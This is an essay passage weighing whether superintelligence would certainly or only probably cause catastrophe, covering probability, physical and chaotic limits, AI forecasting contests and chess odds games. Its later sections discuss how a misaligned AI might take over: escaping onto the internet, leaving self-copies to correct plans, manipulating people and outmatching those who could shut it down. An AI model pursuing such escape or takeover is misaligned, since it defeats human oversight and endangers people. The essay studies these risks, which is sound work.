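# Whether superintelligence is certain or only likely to cause catastrophe, and why limited superhuman power could be enough

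## The objection and the terms needed to weigh it

Superintelligence usually means an AI that would clearly outperform the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, though Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that current models are becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities. Some researchers warn that a superintelligence could kill much of humanity or permanently end human control over the future. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, traces this worry to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that at some stage we should "have to expect the machines to take control".

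In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini found little consensus on how seriously to take the warning: a small but vocal group thinks extinction is the default result of advanced AI, others think catastrophe is unlikely but worth preparing for, and others doubt that the risk deserves even that much attention.

A common objection to the warning is that nothing is omnipotent. A superintelligence would run on physical machines that need power and repair, it would obey the laws of physics, and it would face some eight billion people who have armies, police forces and a strong wish to stay alive. On this view, an AI with limits may do only limited harm, and even if somebody can describe how it could do much worse, nobody can show that this must happen.

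The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, who is himself worried, supplies what he considers the best sceptical reply, and it makes the objection stronger. People have usually let innovation run and dealt with the problems as they came up. Asbestos and leaded petrol went badly, but for each such case Nielsen counts thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. Those institutions would have AI to help them too. (Nielsen expects the strategy to work in the short term and is much less confident in it after that.)

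The objection combines two separate questions. The first is how much power a catastrophe requires and whether a superintelligence would have that much. The second is how likely a catastrophe is once an AI has that power. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. For example, several governments could kill hundreds of millions of people with nuclear weapons, even though none of them is omnipotent, but we can't tell from this how likely they are to do it.

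### Superintelligent, superhuman, superdangerous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of superintelligence in 2014. As Häggström quotes it, the word covers any mind that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition compares the mind with humans and does not imply infinite ability. Nielsen says that such systems would still be constrained by physics, chemistry, biology, economics and computational complexity (the amount of calculation a problem requires), even if their abilities seemed close to magic to people today. A power with such limits is bounded, however far it exceeds human ability. The first sentence of the objection is therefore true, and it is consistent with Bostrom's definition.

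Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, drew a distinction in his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that is more useful here than the word "superintelligence". He calls an AI "superhuman" if it outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, and "superdangerous" if it is superhuman and would also pose a significant threat to humanity if it had goals whose execution could be catastrophic. The skills that make a superhuman AI superdangerous include strategic reasoning, persuasion and manipulation, developing new technologies, and hacking. An AI that was superhuman at proving theorems, folding proteins and translating poetry might have none of these skills.

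Because of the second "if" in that definition, a superdangerous AI need not have bad goals. The term concerns only the AI's power, or what it could do, and not how likely it is to do it.

Bengio adds that an AI need not be supremely intelligent, completely general, or better than people at everything to become a major threat. His example is a virus, which has no intelligence but which he thinks could destroy humanity. The example shows that something can be destructive without being intelligent, but not that an AI with a given set of skills would have a virus's power to spread and kill. Bales and colleagues say the argument depends on an AI's skill at tasks that help it gain power. They suggest "supercapability" as a better label than "superintelligence" because it doesn't imply consciousness or that intelligence is one unified thing.

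### A scale of harm

"Harm" covers everything from a car crash to human extinction, and an argument that holds at one end of that range may fail at the other. Four grades of severity are enough for most purposes.

| Grade | What happens | Can people recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | Death or damage on the scale of ordinary accidents and crimes | Yes |
| Catastrophe | A large share of humanity dies, or civilisation suffers grave damage | Perhaps |
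| Takeover | AI systems gain control that humans can no longer reverse, with or without mass death | Not their control, though they may live on |
| Extinction | No humans remain | No |

Some outcomes in the first row are serious despite the label "minor". Bales and colleagues mention pedestrians killed by self-driving cars and AI-generated images used in misinformation campaigns. They call such outcomes tragic but far below the scale of a catastrophe.

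Where a catastrophe begins is partly a matter of choice. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that "global catastrophic risk" has no single crisp definition. Forecasters need one, so that somebody can tell afterwards whether the event took place. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore set two thresholds for its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range political and economic questions) estimated the probabilities of various global disasters. According to the institute's write-up with Rose Hadshar, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000.

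Both thresholds are high. Ten per cent of the present population is about 800 million people. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that perhaps nothing in recorded history would meet the first threshold, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades to do so. The second threshold is far higher. An event that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 survivors, 160 times the tournament's limit for extinction.

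The distance between those lines affects what an argument has to show. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint that sorts the routes to disaster without assigning them probabilities, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist that severe disruption is a much weaker claim than extinction. People live scattered across the planet in very different conditions, so anyone who argues for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and plain survival would all fail everywhere. An objector may be right to find that hard to believe, but this is not a reason to doubt that AI could cause 800 million deaths.

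Takeover is hard to measure by the number of deaths. It could be violent, but Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slow version in which people hand over more and more decisions until they have no realistic way to take them back, perhaps while remaining alive and prosperous. A takeover without deaths would not have met either of the tournament's two thresholds.

The term "existential catastrophe" fills that gap. It means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Other definitions differ in wording and somewhat in scope. The philosopher Toby Ord's, as Hadshar reports it, is "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why a definition limited to extinction would be too narrow. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation,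 or a totalitarian regime might use new technology to rule the whole world permanently. Those who study the worst outcomes care about such cases at least as much as about extinction. Greaves also notes that requiring permanence is awkward, because people living just after a takeover could not be certain that it was existential when it might still turn out to be short-lived.

The categories of catastrophe and existential catastrophe overlap, but neither contains the other. A plague that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one if the world later rebuilt. A peaceful, irreversible takeover would be existential even if almost nobody died. This distinction complicates "P(doom)", the popular shorthand for a person's credence (degree of belief, stated as a probability) that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios reports that some people who give a figure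 mean literal extinction, while others include wider outcomes, so two people who both answer "10%" may be estimating the probability of different things.

### Possible, probable, certain

To say that catastrophe is possible is to claim that at least one course of events leads to it without breaking a law of nature. This claim is hard to refute because it is so weak, and refuting it would require proof that no such course exists. The objection that nothing is omnipotent doesn't prove this. It implies that some feats are impossible, but it would rule out catastrophe only if catastrophe required one of those feats. Blocking one route isn't enough either, since there may be others. But the mere possibility of catastrophe tells us little about how much to worry, since people board airliners even though any flight could crash.

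To say that disaster is certain is to claim that every course of events ends in it, so one live way of surviving refutes the claim. A live possibility has to be more than conceivable. A solar storm could conceivably burn out the right data centre at the right time, but that coincidence does not count as live. A developer finding the fault during testing and shutting the system down does count, unless someone can show why it would not happen. The last part of the objection, that nobody can show disaster must follow, is therefore a good reply to a claim of certainty. The title of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is phrased as such a claim.

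The same reply barely weakens a claim that catastrophe is probable. A competent engineer would close a bridge that had a one-in-ten chance of collapsing under the next lorry, even though its collapse is not guaranteed. "Almost certain" is also a claim about probability. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 97% has already allowed a 3% chance of survival, so a critic who describes a way of surviving must also argue that its probability is higher than 3%.

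Evidence can change a probability without proving anything. Suppose someone's credence in a catastrophe is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Then a safety test fails, and they judge such a failure to be three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The odds become 3 to 9, and the credence rises to 25%. A passed test would lower it. Most of the evidence about catastrophe can be used in this way, which people overlook when they demand proof. Bales and colleagues tell readers to take the arguments for catastrophe as aiming at plausibility, "rather than very high probability or proof".

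The word "risk" already allows for uncertainty, since calling something a risk means that it has a nonzero probability of going wrong. Häggström makes this point while defending a standard argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity. The argument could fail if there is an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent being would both discover and obey, because a superintelligence with destructive goals might then drop them. Häggström doubts this but can't rule it out, so he gives it a probability between zero and one, and the risk falls accordingly. To illustrate, if the chance of catastrophe would otherwise be 20%, and there is an even chance that such a morality removes the danger entirely, a 10% chance remains. The argument's conclusion still holds because that probability is not zero.

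A nonzero probability is a very low bar. Nearly everything clears it, so a reader could fairly ask why anyone should care. Häggström warns in a footnote that "nonzero" tends to suggest "very small", which is not what he means, and puts his own figure for the next hundred years at around 10%. The disagreement is about the size of the probability. Not everyone uses the word "risk" as he does. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes at least four senses in use, one of which is the cause of an unwanted event rather than its probability.

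### If someone builds it

Many claims about superintelligence begin with an "if". The probability of one thing given another is called a conditional probability, and it can be far higher than the probability of the thing outright. For example, someone might think there is a 40% chance that anyone builds a superintelligence this century, and that catastrophe is 90% likely if anyone does. Superintelligence built this century then contributes 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, or 36 percentage points, to their overall probability of catastrophe, so the 90% and 36% figures express the same opinion.

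Thirty-six per cent is also only a contribution, because the other 60% of futures may have dangers of their own:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | built) × P(built) + P(catastrophe | not built) × P(not built)

The vertical bar means "given". If the same person sees a 5% chance of catastrophe in a century without superintelligence, the second product adds 3 percentage points, and the total is 39%. That product can be above zero even if only catastrophes caused by AI count, since *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that an AI could pose an existential risk without being superintelligent or even as capable as a human.

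Real forecasts show the same gap. Hadshar reports that superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament gave a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Their median rose to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour across the board had arrived by 2070, though the wording of the two questions differed slightly.

Much apparent disagreement comes from mixing up the two kinds of figure. People who answer the warning by saying that superintelligence is many decades away are lowering the estimated chance that anyone builds it soon. They may be right, but as Nielsen observes, the delay does not change what would happen if somebody eventually built it.

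The conditional figure can be split again into the probability that a superintelligence has enough power to cause a catastrophe and the probability that, if it does, a catastrophe follows. Someone who holds to 90% must be at least 90% confident of each step, or about 95% confident of each if they trust them equally. An objector would therefore do better to dispute one of these steps than to try to prove that disaster can be avoided. For example, an argument that a superintelligence has only an even chance of gaining enough power would cap the conditional figure at 50%, and its contribution to the total at 20%, whatever the AI wants.

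## What no superintelligence could do

Someone who doubts that a superintelligence could gain enough power to cause a catastrophe can start with the limits that no amount of intelligence removes. These come from physics, from mathematics, from the way small errors grow, and from facts that nobody has collected yet. The dispute is about how far above human ability these limits lie and which plans would run into them.

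### Distance, heat and atoms

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists several physical barriers in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about the good that powerful AI could do. Nothing travels faster than light, and nobody can unstir a pudding. A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

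Two of these limits are easy to quantify. Light takes about 0.067 seconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, halfway round the Earth, so an AI spread over the whole planet would need at least 0.13 seconds to get a reply from its far side. That is slow for a computer, but still faster than a person can react to a flash of light. The minimum energy for erasing a bit, known as the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, so one watt could power at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per second. Existing chips use far more energy than the minimum, so engineers can still make them much more efficient before reaching this limit.

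AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, derives another barrier from the second law of thermodynamics. A being that could track individual gas atoms could let only the fast ones through a gate, making one side hot and the other cold without doing any work. The second law forbids this. If a superintelligence obeys that law, it can't measure and predict the motion of atoms in detail, so it can't simulate the world atom by atom from measurements. People have never been able to do that either, but they still built nuclear weapons.

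### Problems that outgrow any computer

Computational complexity theory studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. The standard example is the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips. Twenty allow about 6 × 10¹⁶, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need almost two years to check them all. For 25 cities it would need about ten million years. In the time this computer takes for 20 cities, one a thousand times faster could check every trip through only 22.

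There are much cleverer methods than checking every trip, but no known exact method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Many tasks an AI might need to do, such as planning and proving theorems, are hard in the same way.

The technology writer Ramez Naam used this to argue against runaway self-improvement. Suppose that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its makers could then design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the makers, which is 70% of its own level, and self-improvement would peter out. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on technology and statistics, replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could copy itself, which gives 100% of its own level with almost no effort, so the model can't be literally right. Gwern adds that the calculation assumes fixed computing power, but a capable system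 could acquire more.

Gwern also criticizes the general argument behind such claims. The argument is roughly that important tasks are computationally hard and hard tasks can be solved only when they're small, so the best agent will solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals and gain only slightly from it. His most practical objection is that almost nobody needs the exact answer. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities and towns that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. On a 10,000-kilometre journey, that error would be less than five kilometres.

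Complexity theory also ignores constant factors by design. It describes how quickly a problem gets harder as it grows, so it treats two machines alike even if one is hundreds of times faster. Go is very hard in this formal sense, but computers still beat every human at it.

Small advantages can also grow over repeated contests. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with a 2016 chess program's rating of 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

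Approximation doesn't help with everything. A key to a well-made cipher is useless if a single digit is wrong, and I think the objector is on the firmest ground in cases like this. But attackers rarely need to solve the mathematical problem, because they can break into the laptop that holds the key instead. Gwern points to the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency, which show that the agency intercepted computers in the post and planted bugs in them, stole keys, tapped cables and exploited faults in ordinary software.

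### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain why no real intellect could come close. Many systems are chaotic, so a small error in measuring them grows exponentially. Since every measurement has some error, predictions about these systems eventually become unreliable.

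The companion piece, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), works this out for an idealised pinball table. Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with a gap of L = 5 cm between them. There is no friction and every bounce is perfect. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball arrives slightly to one side of where the player intended. The disk is curved, so the ball hits the surface at a slightly different angle. This angle is off by at least the sideways error divided by R, and the reflection doubles it. The ball then crosses a gap of at least L before it hits the next disk, and the two possible paths spread apart all the way:

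new error ≥ (2L / R) × old error = 5 × old error

Even if the first error is only as wide as an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it doesn't stay small for long.

| Collisions | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 3 | 0.0000125 mm |
| 6 | 0.0016 mm |
| 9 | 0.2 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After twelve collisions the error is larger than a disk's radius, so a ball aimed at the centre of the next disk may miss it. More thinking doesn't help, because the geometry isn't the difficult part. A more precise launcher doesn't help either, because under quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position more exactly would make its velocity less certain.

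A player with better equipment can still predict more bounces. Someone who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of the ball by the fourth bounce, whereas a player with the atomic launcher, which is a million times more precise, can track it for about twelve. Each fivefold improvement in precision adds one more bounce. *Limits of the Technological Singularity (2020)* reports the same pattern for a simple chaotic equation, where measuring the starting state a million times more accurately extended the forecast from 49 seconds to 74.

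Weather forecasting is the best-known example. Heninger and Johnson write that current simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days, and *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 or 16 days, however good the data. If both figures are right, the best conceivable forecaster could predict the weather less than a week further ahead than we can now.

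Averages can often be predicted even when details can't. Nobody can forecast the exact temperature in Paris on a given afternoon next July, but it will probably be warmer than in January. Heninger and Johnson accept this, but add that in some chaotic systems even the averages drift unpredictably.

### Steering without foresight

Heninger concludes from this result that if you can't predict what will happen, you can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Gwern disputed that inference in the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong. Professional players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores well and brings it back, and stay away from the chaotic part of the table, instead of trying to foresee twelve bounces. Heninger also describes this technique, but takes it to show how chaos limits a player. Gwern replies that professionals can keep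 a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to go on.

I think Gwern has the stronger argument. The calculation holds for a player who launches the ball and then only watches. But a controller might see the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and be able to nudge it back on course. The error would then grow fivefold, to about half a millimetre, before the next correction removed most of it. The controller could keep the ball in play indefinitely without anyone knowing where it would have been after twelve uncorrected bounces.

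Engineers do this with real systems. The hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fast control systems hold it in place, and Gwern notes that those systems aren't very clever. A rigid pendulum will balance upside down, without sensors or forecasts, if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. According to Gwern, a controller that has plenty of speed, predictive quality or strength of intervention can manage with less of the other two.

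He also observes that someone who badly wanted a high score could cheat. They could guide the ball with a magnet, or open the back of the machine and change the settings, and chaos theory doesn't rule out either method.

### Missing data and slow experiments

Amodei thinks we should treat intelligence as economists treat labour or capital, and ask how much an extra unit of it would add. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Similarly, particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

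His list of limiting factors includes the physical laws and chaos already described, and the speed of the outside world. Cells divide at their own pace, an animal experiment may take months, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The list also includes constraints that people impose, such as laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits.

Despite these bottlenecks, he thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten times, though he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. He stresses that these are guesses, and he has a commercial interest in AI. Still, someone can take the bottlenecks seriously and also believe in a tenfold acceleration.

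Amodei adds that constraints that are hard in the short run may soften later, since AI could invent ways to learn from cell cultures what used to require live animals. A commenter on *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, the LessWrong copy of the essay, goes further and doubts anyone can be confident that a given bottleneck has no way round it. That doubt is fair, but the objector doesn't need every bottleneck to last forever, because a delay of a few years could be enough for people to notice a problem and act.

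Constraints that come from people protect us less than they seem to. Amodei says that an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues the goals its makers intended, wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get its way. He sets aside misaligned AI, which has goals nobody intended, as a matter of risk, but that is the case in dispute here. A misaligned AI would have no reason of its own to wait for a clinical trial, though it would still have to get past the people who can refuse it laboratories, money and electricity because they own them.

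The amount of data needed depends on the task. One participant in the pinball discussion argued that no AI could design a deadly virus without many laboratory experiments. Another answered that people can already design an mRNA vaccine in two days, even if testing, manufacture and approval take a year or more. The design is quick because scientists spent decades on the experiments behind it and published the results. An AI would have those results too, and nobody knows all the dangerous things it could work out from the existing literature.

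### Benthall's argument about self-improvement

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, builds the shortage of data into a formal argument. His target is the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself, uses its new ability to improve itself further, and races ahead of everyone. Bostrom modelled this by dividing the effort that goes into improvement by the system's resistance to it. If effort rises with intelligence and resistance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that resistance may rise as well, because the easy discoveries come first. Let both rise in a straight line with intelligence I:

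rate of growth = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

The letters a, b, c and d stand for positive constants. As I becomes large, b and d stop mattering and the rate settles towards a/c. Growth is then steady, with no explosion. (Steady growth can still be fast if a/c is large, and nobody has measured it.)

Benthall then asks how hard it would be for a system to make itself better at prediction, which he regards as a central part of intelligence. He models the system as an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a prior, a set of initial probabilities for its hypotheses, and revises them as data arrive. Such a system might try to improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately until its calculations are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can't choose a better prior by thinking, because the prior is by definition whatever it believed before it learned anything. That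 leaves better data, which it can get only by interacting with the world, so self-modification alone soon stops improving its predictions.

The argument is valid for the reasoner that Benthall describes, but I doubt that we can learn much from it about the systems people would build. Accuracy has a maximum, but exact Bayesian calculation requires far too much computation for most realistic problems, so actual systems use crude approximations and may have a great deal of room to improve.

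The claim about the prior also depends on an idealisation. Benthall's reasoner already has every hypothesis, but real reasoners have to think of them. Amodei's history of CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, is an example. Biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but by his account it took another 25 years for people to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The delay was partly due to the time needed for experiments and partly because nobody had thought of the idea. Also, where the rules are fully known, as in Go, a program can produce its own data by playing against itself.

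The largest gap is between a system that modifies itself in isolation and one with an internet connection and developers who keep buying it chips. Benthall puts no upper bound on what better data could add, and says that estimating how hard the data would be to get requires a model of the system's surroundings. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that a sufficiently intelligent system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate the world completely. So even if he is right about everything else, he has only given a reason to expect slower self-improvement and hasn't shown that a superintelligence would be weak once built. He says the argument isn't decisive, but still recommends that people worry about something else.

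### How well AI predicts in 2026

Forecasting contests now give some evidence of how much better than the best human forecasters a predictor could be. People and AI systems give probabilities for events such as an election result or the price of oil, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known.

AI systems were behind professional forecasters until recently. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the results of quarterly contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus (2026) announced in February that humans were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake its professionals by the middle of 2027. Ten of those professionals then beat the leading AI systems in a 99-question contest that ran from January to May, according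 to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. One man in Texas, Jeffrey Liang, built the winning system and says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

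A single cup doesn't settle whether AI or humans forecast better, because the human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world and the questions covered only about four months. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had already claimed a tie on a separate benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this benchmark compares new AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but its objection is reasonable. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested on the benchmark by 11 August had clearly beaten the market prices they were given as a starting point.

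Where AI has an edge, it seems to come more from speed and breadth than from deep insight. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen estimates that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes trying a rival company's system, which read 16 websites within two minutes and answered after five.

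All this is consistent with a superintelligence having a finite advantage. Skill matters in forecasting human affairs: Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Nobody knows how much further ahead a better mind could forecast. There may be a limit to how far ahead politics can be predicted, as there is for weather, and the best forecasters may already be close to it.

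Planning also requires conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the planner does one thing rather than another. These contests mostly leave them out. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI was improving on conditional questions but was still behind the top superforecasters.

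### Which plans fail

The limits rule out some plans that people attribute to a superintelligence. It couldn't plant one false rumour today, then do nothing more, and know that ten years of unpredictable reactions would bring down a particular government on a particular day. It also couldn't count on an untested technology working the first time if the design depended on measurements nobody had made. In general, a plan is likely to fail if it is long, depends on the details of a chaotic system, and leaves no chance to correct mistakes.

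One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay, pointed out that chaotic systems are easy to steer, because a tiny push can have a large effect if you know where to apply it. Another replied that this works only with continuing contact, since the system drifts away once the pushing stops. Opponents who watch the situation more closely could cancel a small push before it grew, and could make themselves hard to predict by basing some of their decisions on random numbers.

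Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may protect people from manipulation in a similar way. If nobody can predict exactly how you will respond, it is harder to control you precisely over a long period. But swindlers succeed without predicting anyone's exact response. They try something, see how the victim reacts, and adjust.

So a superintelligence would have to rely on plans that it could correct along the way, or on plans that would work however the details turned out. Correction takes sensors, communications and some means of acting, all of which have to keep working for as long as the plan does. The objector is right that people may be able to find these and cut them off. But an AI that lost contact with a plan could still have it corrected if it had left behind something able to observe and adjust, such as a copy of itself. Whether people could find and stop all the copies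 depends on how the AI's abilities compare with theirs, which we can't determine from the limits on any possible mind.

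## How far an advantage in skill goes against greater resources

The main argument that a limited AI could still defeat humanity has two premises.

1. The outcome of a conflict depends on the difference between the two sides, and not on how far the stronger side is from omnipotence.
2. A superintelligence would be better than people at planning, persuasion, scientific research and hacking, so it would have an advantage in any conflict that these skills decide.

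If both are true, a finite lead could be enough to win. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the bolder claim that strong superiority in only one or two respects may give an AI a decisive advantage.

It's hard to deny that what matters is how an AI's abilities compare with its opponents', just as a burglar only needs to be able to open your lock, not every lock. But the claim that the AI would be more capable than its opponents is less secure than it looks, because the usual definition of superintelligence compares an AI with the best individual humans at each task. In a conflict it would face governments, armies and companies, which can do things that no individual can, so an AI could be a better strategist than every living general and still lose to an army.

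The argument needs two more premises to show that catastrophe would follow. The AI must have access to the resources to carry out its plans, and its aims must conflict with ours. The rules of chess make the players opponents, but a superintelligence that wanted what people wanted would have no reason to fight them.

### What a rating gap is worth

Chess players have a formula for the value of a lead in skill. In the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, a player's expected score in a game depends only on d, the player's rating minus the opponent's:

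expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If d is 400, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 91%. If d is 800, it is 1/(1 + 10^(−2)), or about 99%.

| Lead in rating points | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% |

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, not how close either player is to perfect play. A player rated 1600 has the same expected score against a 1200 as a 2800 has against a 2400, even though all four would lose to a good computer. The expected score never reaches 100%, so a finite lead can make victory very likely but can't guarantee it.

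Nobody has Elo ratings for winning over voters or running a war. Skill counts for a great deal in chess, but in noughts and crosses two careful players always draw, so a superintelligence could only draw against a careful child. Chess players also start with equal forces, but an AI in conflict with humanity would not.

### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

Some chess games pit greater skill against greater resources. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program that plays far better than any human, to play games in which it starts with fewer pieces than its opponent. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these versions on his home computers and lets people challenge them on the website Lichess. He also reports their results, so he isn't a neutral observer.

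In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat another program, Komodo, five games to one when Komodo played without a knight. By 2024 the programs had improved. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an unofficial match in which Leela also played without a knight and easily beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The results for a missing rook come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and the result for a missing queen comes from its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

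| What Leela gave up | Opponents | Time for each human | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Club players and masters, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
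| Queen, in return for the opponent's knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 20–14 |

The slow games in Jerusalem are the most careful test, because the players sat together in a chess club and could win prize money. Leela, playing without one of its rooks, scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 155 points over its opponents, so Leela was playing like someone rated 2321, which is the level of a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster.

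Kaufman estimates that at this slow pace a human needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with Leela when it has no rook, and about 2600 when it has no knight. The best humans have ratings around 2800. By the formula, such a player should score about 76% against Leela without its knight and 91% without its rook. (These figures are rough, since only two of the slow games in Jerusalem were at knight odds.)

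Chess gives the objector some support. A program that would easily beat the world champion on equal terms becomes the underdog if it starts without one knight and he has hours to think.

The same handicaps help the human much less in fast games. Leela scored 75% without a rook against some of the best players in the world when they had about three minutes for the game. Kaufman puts the difference between the fast and slow games at about 600 rating points, and since Leela moved quickly in both, the gap comes from the humans' extra time. Defenders who can slow a conflict down may therefore remove much of a cleverer opponent's advantage.

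Leela loses even fast games if its handicap is large enough. Of the masters and grandmasters who played it at queen-for-knight odds, only Xiong had a winning score, though International Master Felix Xie scored 25–32. When Leela gives up its queen and the human gives up nothing, a human of roughly International Master strength can break even in fast games, and anyone much stronger should win.

The chess program Leela keeps the position complicated until its human opponent makes a mistake. Kaufman checked the Jerusalem games with a separate program that grades the accuracy of each player's moves. When Leela played without a rook, nobody beat it with less than 97% accuracy, and some people lost with 90% to 92%.

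Conditions in chess favour the AI in several ways. The handicaps are small. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns and a knight three, Leela still has 92% of its opponent's material without a knight and 77% without a queen. An AI that escaped onto the internet would begin with a tiny fraction of what humanity owns. Chess also has fixed rules and no hidden information, so a program can practise against itself millions of times, and nobody can practise overthrowing a government that way. The human players weren't allowed computer help, whereas people in a real conflict would use AI systems of their own, if they could trust them, and could try to shut the hostile AI down.

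However, a chess player like Leela can capture an enemy bishop but can't pay it to change sides, which is an important limitation.

### Pizarro in Peru

In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 Spaniards captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, with an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. A year later they were in Cuzco, the capital. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses the conquistadors as its example of people who turned a relatively small lead in science, technology and planning into domination, without having better brains than the people they conquered.

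The Spaniards had horses, steel and guns. They also knew, as Atahualpa did not, that Hernán Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler in Mexico thirteen years earlier and used him to control his subjects. Pizarro did much the same with Atahualpa, who went on giving orders from captivity. His officials obeyed them and collected a roomful of gold for his captors.

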